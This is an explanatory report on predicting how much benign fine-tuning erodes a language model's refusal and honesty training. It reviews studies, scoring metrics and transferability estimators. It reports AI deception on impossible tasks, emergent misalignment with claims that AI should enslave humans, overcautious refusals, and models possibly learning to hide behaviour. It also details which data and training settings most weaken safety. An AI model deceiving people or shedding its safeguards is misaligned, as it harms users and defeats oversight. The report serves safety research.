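# Predicting whether safety training will survive fine-tuning and a change of domain

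## What a forecast of safety loss has to predict

Safety training aims to make a large language model refuse harmful requests, stay honest and avoid other harmful behaviour. Many organisations then train the model further on their own material, so that it can answer customers, summarise medical notes or write code in a house style. This extra training, called fine-tuning, can weaken the safety behaviour even when the new data contain nothing harmful, and developers usually find out by testing the finished model. A forecast before fine-tuning would let them change the data, pick another model or plan extra tests.

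### How developers train refusal and honesty into a model

The first stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the true next token becomes more probable. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity to maximise as

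L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where the u's are the tokens of the text, k is how many earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ stands for the weights. The amount of text is enormous. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document a family of open models whose pretraining ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. A model at this point continues text fluently, but nothing has steered it away from harmful continuations. Such base models reproduce the patterns of their data indiscriminately, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts it, misinformation and toxicity included.

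Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, described a recipe that developers still broadly follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written to sample requests. People also compare alternative answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to turn their preferences into a score. In reinforcement learning, the model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the supervised version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons. Safety examples can be added at any of these steps, and *Safety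 Mid-Training* (2026) adds them earlier, between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests takes little data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, on the mixture. Between 500 and 1,000 examples were enough to cut harmful answers substantially. With 2,000, the model became overcautious on more than half of a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to shoot a photo. Since so few examples can teach refusal, a few hundred others could plausibly disrupt it, though these experiments didn't test that.

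OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method that replaced this in GPT-5, which sets the reward for an answer to its helpfulness times its safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. On borderline requests, the model therefore gets the most reward by giving general guidance without the operational details. OpenAI still trains models to refuse some requests outright. For example, in 2026 it trained its model Astra to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably.

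Honesty training works similarly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave the model tasks it could not complete, with broken tools or missing files, and rewarded it for admitting this. On coding tasks of this kind, 17% of the model's responses were deceptive, compared with 47% for the earlier model o3. On questions about images that the testers had removed, the rates were 9% and 87%. Ordinary data can make a model less honest. Some datasets reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty, according to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), and a company could fine-tune on such a dataset without noticing anything wrong with it.

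### What full fine-tuning and LoRA change

Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Most safety training is itself fine-tuning, but forecasters are concerned with the fine-tuning that comes after it, often at a different organisation. Fine-tuning is benign when the data contain no harmful content and the developer does not intend to weaken safety.

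Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. For a weight matrix θ₀ and an input x, *BaLoRA* (2026), which builds on the method, gives the output as

y = θ₀x + θ_B θ_A x

If θ₀ has k rows and d columns, then θ_B is k by r and θ_A is r by d, with r far smaller than k or d. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 16, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 131,072, a 128th as many. The reduction can be much larger across a whole model, and *LoRA* (2021), the original paper, reports a 10,000-fold reduction for the 175-billion-weight GPT-3.

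Training starts with θ_B at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the developer can add the product θ_Bθ_A to θ₀ and release a single ordinary set of weights. Fine-tuning can override the safety training even though θ₀ is frozen, because the layer adds the contributions of θ₀ and θ_Bθ_A, and the second can cancel the first. Freezing θ₀ makes the change easy to undo if the developer has kept θ_B and θ_A separate.

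### Further training and new settings

Retention is the share of a behaviour that remains after fine-tuning. If a model refused 95% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 76% after, its retention is 76/95, or 80%. The same change looks more alarming when measured by attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, because that rate rises from 5% to 24%, nearly five times as high. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs to know the refusal rate before fine-tuning to interpret either.

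A model's refusal score before fine-tuning does not determine how much of that refusal it retains. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports a test on two copies of Pythia, a small open model. Each copy received 500 million extra tokens of pretraining, one on web text and the other on safety text, and both then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Before DPO, the safety-text copy had a slightly lower refusal score than the web-text copy, at 79.6. After DPO, it had the higher score, at 69.1, which was about 87% of its earlier score.

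Further training can also improve safety. When Ettinger and colleagues extended reinforcement learning on their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. A forecaster therefore has to predict the direction of the change in safety as well as its size.

Whether a behaviour holds in a new setting is a separate question from whether it survives fine-tuning, because the weights may not change at all. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 twice for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. It answered in full when the wording read like a specification exercise but refused when the request sounded more like a plan. Bianchi and colleagues found that models that had learned safety from questions ("How do I...?") still obeyed harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than models that had learned it from instructions.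 The setting can also improve behaviour. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its claude.ai website in 2026, the safety instructions that the site places before each conversation improved the model's handling of harm.

Domain transfer means using a model in a setting unlike the one its safety training covered, with or without further training. Fine-tuning and domain transfer often happen together, as when a company fine-tunes a chat model and then gives it control of a web browser. To separate their effects, a tester has to run both the original and the fine-tuned model in the new setting. If the original also fails there, fine-tuning did not cause the failure.

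### The model, the dataset and the behaviour

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem by a model, a dataset and a failure mode, which is a kind of misbehaviour such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster, a person or a program, gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will meaningfully increase that misbehaviour. The question can't be answered without all three. The Pythia result shows why the model must be specified. The failure mode must be specified because a dataset that makes a model more sycophantic may not affect its refusals.

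Someone also has to decide what counts as an increase. Chen and colleagues asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. With that many answers, a shift of half a percentage point can be statistically significant, so they also required the shift to exceed the same model's drift after fine-tuning on harmless factual questions. A hospital might prefer a simpler rule, such as counting any fall in the refusal rate of ten percentage points or more. These rules can give different outcomes for the same run, so the choice of rule can determine whether the forecast was right.

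The behaviour in the triple can be unrelated to the subject of the data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The resulting model's answers to questions unrelated to programming included dangerous advice, deception and claims that AI should enslave humans. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data. It makes forecasting much harder, since a reviewer could spot every security hole in the dataset and still have no reason to test the model with questions about humanity.

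The evidence a forecaster can use depends on access. The training data are usually available. Anyone who holds the model can also inspect its weights and activations (the numbers a network computes internally while processing a text), but a customer who fine-tunes a proprietary model through a company's online service cannot. Results from other models fine-tuned on the same data help too, if those runs have already been done. A forecaster may not use the outcome of the run in question, because the forecast has to come before the developer commits to the full run, though a short trial run can supply some of the evidence. Chen and colleagues even withheld each model's exact drift threshold from their forecasters, because computing it takes six fine-tuning runs on the target model.

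### How to score a forecast

Attack success rate depends on how testers count refusals. For one of their tests, Bianchi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with "No" or "I am sorry". A model with GPT-5's training may give a safe, general answer without any such phrase, and a keyword count would record that as a successful attack. OpenAI has a language model grade whether each output is unsafe. On one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round refusals, 99.5% of the GPT-5 reasoning model's outputs passed, roughly equivalent to an attack success rate of 0.5%. A forecaster trained on one kind of count and tested on the other will seem less accurate than it is.

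Suppose the measurement is settled and a forecaster has given a probability of harm for each of eight fine-tuning runs, where "harm" means a fall of at least ten percentage points in the refusal rate. The numbers below are invented.

| Run | Forecast probability of harm | Fall in refusal (points) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 40 | yes |
| B | 0.6 | 4 | no |
| C | 0.4 | 20 | yes |
| D | 0.3 | 6 | no |
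| E | 0.2 | 2 | no |
| F | 0.2 | 0 | no |
| G | 0.1 | 3 | no |
| H | 0.1 | 1 | no |

Correlation measures whether higher forecasts go with larger losses, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 0.80, but it drops to 0.44 without run A. Correlations over a handful of runs often depend on a single extreme case in this way.

AUROC is the chance that the forecaster ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. Two harmful runs and six harmless ones make twelve pairs. The forecaster orders all of them correctly except one, where it ranks B, a harmless run, above C, a harmful one, so its AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92.

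A developer deciding whether to go ahead needs a cut-off as well as a ranking. With a cut-off of 0.5, the forecaster flags A and B and gets six of the eight runs right, but a forecaster who always says "no harm" does equally well. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on harmful runs (one of two) and harmless runs (five of six), which gives the first forecaster 67% and the second 50%. Plain accuracy would also be misleading on Chen and colleagues' test set, where only 95 of 426 triples showed harm, so always predicting "no harm" would be right about 78% of the time.

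The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, and lower is better. The forecasts in the table score 0.119. Halving every forecast would leave the ranking, the AUROC and the correlation unchanged, but would worsen the Brier score to 0.142 because the forecasts would be too low. This matters to anyone who has to decide whether a risk is worth taking, and so needs events forecast at 40% to happen about 40% of the time.

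These scores should be compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate, which is how often harm occurs across runs. A method that can't beat that score adds nothing. A forecaster who answered 0.25 for every run in the table would get a Brier score of 0.1875, and the invented forecaster does better than that, so it has learned something. In real use the base rate has to come from earlier runs, and it is best to compute it separately for each behaviour, because some failures appear after fine-tuning far more often than others.

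### Why cost matters

The obvious alternative to a forecast is to fine-tune the model and test it. For a small LoRA run on a thousand examples, that may be the sensible choice, and a predictor that needs hours of computation on the same hardware would be useless. But testing also takes computation. The protocol of Chen and colleagues requires 4,000 answers per failure mode for each fine-tuned model, or 64,000 across all 16. Even with that much testing, fine-tuning took more resources than any other part of building their benchmark, so the researchers did not train every model on every dataset. With a few dozen candidate datasets to compare, a method that only reads the data starts to look attractive.

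Costs are higher for a full model. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their 32-billion-weight model cost about $2.75 million and took 56 days. Post-training took roughly nine of those days, with several runs at each stage to find good settings. While they were developing the recipe on a smaller model, evaluation alone used between 10% and 20% of their computing budget. A forecast that ruled out even a few bad runs would save enough money to cover its own cost.

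Forecasting can also be worthwhile when it saves no money. Testing after fine-tuning can find a harmful model only once it exists, and Chen and colleagues point out that AI systems now run fine-tuning experiments with no human present to catch the result. Repairing the model with repeated rounds of safety training can overfit it to the tests that exposed the fault, and may teach it to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. A warning before fine-tuning avoids both problems if it is accurate enough for a developer to act on.

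## How much ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal

The founding result on harmless data comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's online service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta. The training data were Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also attached an image encoder to the Llama model and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about pictures. Each run lasted one epoch, or one pass through the data.

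Each model was given 330 harmful instructions before and after each run, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and attack success is the share of answers that scored 5. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised attack success from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the rates were slightly lower, at 23.9% and 12.1%. LLaVA-Instruct raised Llama's rate from 0% to 18.8%. If every answer below the top score counts as safe, retention on Alpaca was 72% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 84% for Llama. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples for five epochs raised attack success much more, to 88.8%.

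After benign fine-tuning, refusal was consistently weaker for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories of harm. A forecaster could therefore predict the average across categories correctly and still be badly wrong about fraud.

### Some runs remove most refusals and others remove none

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest losses of refusal in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples raised attack success from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra safety training beforehand brought the starting rate to zero but did not prevent the collapse. The fine-tuning also damaged other abilities. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of four-option questions, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Few developers would release such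 a model, so these figures partly reflect fine-tuning that went wrong.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used gentler settings. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, with LoRA on 14,624 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially for both models on both datasets. But when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, compliance fell on average. The service logged a safety check on each finished model, and the researchers suspect there were further safeguards during training or use. Forecasts of fine-tuning through a company's service therefore have to allow for safeguards that customers can't see.

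Several of the same researchers later argued in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) that studies of this kind choose their training settings arbitrarily. The team trained four open models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers. For each model and task, they kept the version that performed best, as a developer would. They then used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to classify these versions' answers to 1,840 harmful questions.

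That gives 16 combinations of model and task. The share of unsafe answers fell in five of them and rose sharply in two. After training on ARC, a science quiz with one-letter answers, it went from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3-8B. But models trained on ARC had also begun to answer harmful questions with single letters, and Llama Guard judged many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The share rose in the other nine combinations too, but by more than three percentage points in only one.

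The effect of fine-tuning on refusal also varies widely in speech models. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three audio models on harmless spoken questions from the SD-QA dataset. Their headline figure of 87% attack success came from examples picked for their closeness to harmful requests. Random samples are a better guide to ordinary use, and fine-tuning on them changed attack success by anywhere from a slight drop to a rise of 28 points.

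The table lists these results and two from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which covers training on dialogue summaries (Samsum) and database queries (SQL Create Context). GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Rates are percentages, changes are in percentage points, and the largest rise comes first. The studies used different harmful requests and different judges, so small differences between rows mean little.

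| Model | Fine-tuning data | Training settings | Before | After | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples | Full, 5 epochs, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 | 75.4 | +69.2 | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 Dolly examples | Full, 5 epochs, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 | 73.6 | +66.3 | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | LoRA, 5 epochs, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 | 44.8 | +38.6 | Guo and colleagues |
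| Kimi-Audio | Random 75% of SD-QA | LoRA | 4.6 | 32.7 | +28.1 | Roh and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | OpenAI's service, 1 epoch | 5.5 | 31.8 | +26.3 | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Samsum | More than 600 updates | 1.5 | 25.5 | +24.0 | *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | Full, 1 epoch, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 | 16.1 | +15.8 | Qi and colleagues |
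| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SQL Create Context | More than 600 updates | 1.5 | 14.9 | +13.4 | *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Random 75% of SD-QA | LoRA | 0.2 | 11.0 | +10.8 | Roh and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | LoRA, best of 5 epochs | 5.1 | 6.9 | +1.8 | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | LoRA, 5 epochs, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.3 | 9.1 | +1.8 | Guo and colleagues |
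| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | LoRA, best of 5 epochs | 6.8 | 7.0 | +0.2 | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
| Kimi-Audio | Random 50% of SD-QA | LoRA | 4.6 | 2.9 | −1.7 | Roh and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples | LoRA, 5 epochs, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 | 2.4 | −3.8 | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | LoRA, best of 5 epochs | 27.0 | 8.5 | −18.5 | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |

Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples appears at the top of the table and again second from the bottom. A score computed only from the model and dataset would be the same for both rows, so it would be badly wrong about at least one.

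### Learning rate, batch size and LoRA

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update, and the batch size is the number of examples behind each update. Smaller batches also mean more updates, so a thousand examples give 8 updates per epoch in batches of 128 and 63 in batches of 16. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate for Llama and shrank the batches, harm generally increased. Two studies that used training examples picked for being risky found similar effects. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harm rose to a plateau once the learning rate passed 5 × 10⁻⁵. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), batches of 10 or 20 did much more harm than batches of 50.

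According to Guo and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Minseon Kim and colleagues concludes that aggressive fine-tuning settings cause much of the loss of refusal. Guo and colleagues' own comparison of full fine-tuning with LoRA supports this view. After training on the same 100 examples, Llama had an attack success rate of 75.4% with full fine-tuning and 2.4% with LoRA. The LoRA runs also used a higher learning rate and larger batches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA.

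A separate experiment suggests that the protection is real, at least for small datasets. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Llama model with LoRA on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples for 250 updates, ten times as many updates as in the full fine-tuning run. They had a language model score answers to harmful requests from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The average score was 1.01 before fine-tuning and 1.00 after.

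But cautious settings don't always preserve refusal. Qi and colleagues followed the official recommendations for Llama-2 and still saw attack success rise from 0.3% to 16.1%. The losses that Fraser and colleagues measured in open models came from LoRA with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. LoRA also protected less as the data grew, and how much less depended on the model. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, attack success was 44.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

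Studies disagree about how the number of fine-tuning epochs affects harm. Qi and colleagues found that more epochs did not necessarily increase it. Fraser and colleagues found that it rose or stayed level in open models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues generally saw harm rise in the first two epochs and then decline, and they don't know why. It may decline because an overfitted model becomes worse at answering harmful requests, which would lower its harm score without restoring any refusals.

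Much of the damage can come very early. In the Samsum run, attack success had reached 22.1% after ten updates, by which point 86% of the eventual rise had occurred. In the SQL Create Context run, 90% of the rise had occurred by then. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* suggests this happens because refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer, and these words also produce the largest weight changes at the start of fine-tuning. If so, the length of a run may be of little use for forecasting after the first few updates, and cutting a long run slightly short would not prevent the weakening of refusal.

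### The prompt can change the result after training

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before a conversation. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing so that any difference came from the weights. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, instead recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when people use the model. In their tests on Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on mathematics problems, medical conversations and general instructions, this significantly reduced the rise in unsafe behaviour.

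Roh and colleagues tested a similar remedy on their worst audio models. They left the weights unchanged and added a system prompt telling each model to refuse harmful requests. Attack success on AdvBench, their main set of such requests, dropped to nearly zero. A forecast therefore has to specify the system prompt that the finished model will use, and a company that edits this prompt after launch could invalidate a forecast that was correct when it was made.

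These results suggest that the training settings don't explain the entire loss. They also suggest that fine-tuning often leaves a model able to refuse but less likely to do so. Guo and colleagues found further signs of this when they forced a model's answers to begin with "I'm sorry". The success rate of attacks on the model, which had risen to 59.6%, fell to 2.1% with no change to the weights.

To find out what had changed inside the model, they measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For a harmful request xᵢ and a refusal yᵢ, let gᵢ be the gradient of log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) with respect to one block of weights. Its entries give the rate at which the log probability of the refusal changes as each weight changes. Averaging over N requests gives the matrix

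F = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

and the largest eigenvalue of F measures the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, this eigenvalue had grown 11.2-fold in one of the last layer's weight matrices. For correct answers to science questions it grew only 1.2-fold in a comparable test.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful requests but that its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. They also copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those activations almost entirely determine the next word, so copying them would restore refusal wherever in the network the damage had occurred. They measured the 11.2-fold growth after training, so it helps to explain a loss of refusal but can't be used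 to predict one.

### What the training data contribute

The effect of the data is easiest to see when the training settings stay fixed. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned it on them. The model complied with harmful requests much less often than after training on the datasets' original answers. The questions and training procedure were the same, so the difference must come from the answers. The researchers suggest that what matters is how new the content or format is to the model.

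Wang and colleagues propose a more specific cause. Suppose that a model tends to refuse a harmless question because the wording sounds dangerous. Training it to answer that question rewards it for overcoming a refusal, and it may carry the lesson over to questions that really are dangerous. To test this, they measured the model's inclination to refuse a prompt x with

refusal loss = −(1/T) log p(r | x)

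where r is the sentence "I can't fulfill that request." and T is its length in tokens. A lower value means that the model is more likely to refuse. The researchers then made four versions of the same 100 Alpaca examples by rewording the instructions and keeping the harmless answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each version with identical settings.

| Average refusal loss | Training prompts the model refused beforehand | Harm score after fine-tuning (1 to 5) |
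|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 6% | 1.07 |
| 0.89 | 18% | 1.62 |
| 0.58 | 49% | 1.72 |
| 0.26 | 88% | 2.03 |

Harm rose steadily as the model became more likely to refuse the training prompts, although the example answers never changed. In a larger experiment, fine-tuning on reworded instructions gave the same Llama model a harm score of 2.82, compared with 1.13 for ordinary Alpaca data. Llama Guard flagged none of the reworded examples as harmful, so a filter for harmful content would have removed none of them.

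Anyone with the model can count how often it refuses the training prompts before training begins, but that count isn't enough to predict attack success. In another experiment, the same researchers inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions. With four keywords scattered through each instruction, the model refused 91% of the prompts before fine-tuning, and attack success afterward was 69%. With the same four keywords at the end of each instruction, the model refused 94% beforehand, but attack success was only 5%. This is probably because a model can learn to ignore words in a fixed position without becoming more compliant in general.

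Across nine such conditions, the rank correlation between the initial refusal rate and the final attack success rate was just 0.10. Each condition was run only once, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the contrast between 69% and 5% is large enough to take seriously. Wang and colleagues cannot tell in advance whether an arbitrary dataset offers the model such a shortcut. They also built these datasets to cause trouble. Ordinary instructions rarely provoke refusals, though a dataset full of drug doses or security flaws might provoke more.

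Writing style may also matter. In *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026) studied whether models that write like drunk people become less safe. They fine-tuned models on about nine-tenths of a set of 63,577 messages from Reddit and a website for drunken texts, using LoRA for open models and the companies' own services for closed models where possible. They also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded drunken-sounding text, and prompts telling a model to act drunk. Across five models, these methods made jailbreaks more successful and leaks of private information more common.

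It is less clear that drunkenness was the cause. The fine-tuning taught models to continue casual messages instead of answering requests, so they may have lost some of their habits as assistants. The fine-tuned models also received an extra instruction during testing. A comparison model trained on the same number of sober messages and given a matching instruction would help separate these explanations.

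### Differences between models

In the audio study, whether fine-tuning on speech or text led to more successful attacks depended on the model. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on the same questions, worded similarly to harmful requests, once as recordings and once as transcripts. In Audio Flamingo 3, speech raised the attack success rate from 7.7% to 20.2%, while text lowered it to 2.1%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, speech raised it from 0.2% to 9.4%, and text raised it to 16.4%.

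The researchers attribute this to architecture. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses the encoder's output before passing it to the language model, which may place speech far from the text on which the model learned to refuse. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the output on with little change. For each model, they computed a direction in activation space associated with refusal by subtracting the average activations on requests it had answered from the average on requests it had refused. After training on speech, activations in the later layers moved less far along this direction in both models, and larger drops were associated with higher attack success.

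The explanation is plausible, but it is based on very few models, all with encoders from the same family. The estimate of the refusal direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is also fragile, because the original model answered only one of the 520 harmful requests, and one side of the comparison consists of that single answer.

Models with the same architecture can differ too. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained several 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when safety material entered the data. All the models then received the same safety training and the same fine-tuning on GSM8K. With ordinary text generation, attack success was lower afterwards when the material had entered at the start or after 20% of pretraining. Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know this history, so a forecast may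 have to rely on measurements of the model itself.

### How noise limits any forecast

The result varies even when the model, data and settings are fixed. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run on the open models five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Part of this spread came from testing, because the models generated text with some randomness. On one request for abuse aimed at Asian students, the same fine-tuned model criticised the user on one attempt and produced xenophobic insults on another.

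A forecaster can't predict this random part. Suppose that the expected losses of different runs have a standard deviation of σ_S and that chance adds noise with a standard deviation of σ_N. Even a forecaster who knew every expected loss exactly could reach a correlation with the measured losses of no more than

ρ_max = σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_N²)

A range of nine points across five runs suggests that σ_N is about four points, though that range was the worst case. If the expected losses vary widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points, the ceiling is 0.99 and the noise hardly matters. If their standard deviation is only three points, the ceiling is 0.60. A predictor can therefore do very well on a mix of recipes that do severe damage and recipes that do little, yet fail to rank the less damaging ones that a careful developer would choose between.

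Noise also limits yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose a run has an expected fall in refusals of eight points, with the same four points of noise, and a fall of ten points or more counts as harmful. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance of a harmful result is about 31%. A perfect forecaster would give that probability and still have an expected Brier score of 0.21.

The choice of test adds a different kind of error, which repetition does not remove. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on GSM8K, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found it safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. The result also depends on how the answers are judged. When Wang and colleagues trained a model entirely on reworded instructions, 94% of its answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, but the average harm score was only 2.47 out of 5. Many answers neither refused nor gave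 much help. A forecast therefore has to specify both the test questions and the judge.

Asking more test questions and sampling several answers to each reduces the noise from testing. Averaging over several training runs gives a researcher a better estimate of the expected loss of refusal, and so better data for building a predictor. The average is less useful to a developer who will train and release a single model, because that model may be safer or less safe than the average.

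## How LEEP, H-score and LogME forecast accuracy without training

The problem of forecasting the result of a fine-tuning run predates safety training. It comes from transfer learning, which reuses a model trained on one task as the starting point for another. A developer might have a few thousand labelled photographs of aircraft and dozens of pretrained image models to choose from, and no model is best for every task. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that fine-tuning one model on one dataset, with a proper search for good settings, takes about a day, so comparing ten models would take about ten days.

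A transferability estimator is a score meant to predict how well a model will do on a new task after training, without doing that training. Three of the best known are LEEP, H-score and LogME. Each is computed by running the labelled dataset through the model once, then doing some arithmetic. All three forecast accuracy on the new task, which can improve even if the model refuses fewer harmful requests.

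For choosing a model, the scores only have to put the candidates in the right order. Many studies therefore judge them with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of the scores with the order of the fine-tuned accuracies, one pair of models at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Kendall's τ runs from −1 to 1. If two models are picked at random, the chance that the one with the higher score is also better after fine-tuning is (τ + 1)/2, so a τ of 0.5 means 75%. Some studies use a weighted version that gives more importance to the best models, for which this conversion is only approximate.

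### LEEP: predicting new labels from old ones

Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020) designed LEEP (log expected empirical prediction) for models that already sort inputs into classes. The calculation starts by running the model θ on each new input xᵢ and recording θ(xᵢ)_z, the probability it gives to each of its old labels z. These labels don't have to make sense for the new data. A model trained on animals might give a photograph of a cloud a 30% probability of being a sheep, and that could still help to distinguish clouds from bridges.

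The next step is to estimate which new labels y tend to occur with which old ones. Over n examples,

P̂(y, z) = (1/n) Σ θ(xᵢ)_z, summing over the examples whose correct label is y

P̂(y | z) = P̂(y, z) / P̂(z)

where P̂(z) is the sum of P̂(y, z) over all the new labels. These estimates turn the model's old outputs into a prediction of the new label. LEEP is the average log probability that this prediction gives to the correct labels:

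LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log( Σ_z P̂(yᵢ | z) θ(xᵢ)_z )

The score is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

Four prompts are enough to show the arithmetic. A chatbot has no fixed list of classes, but we can sort its replies into refusals and answers and use those as the two old labels. The new task is to label prompts as harmful or harmless.

| Prompt | Correct label | Probability of refusal | Predicted probability of correct label | Natural log |
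|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.9 | 0.78 | −0.248 |
| 2 | harmful | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.342 |
| 3 | harmless | 0.2 | 0.71 | −0.342 |
| 4 | harmless | 0.1 | 0.78 | −0.248 |

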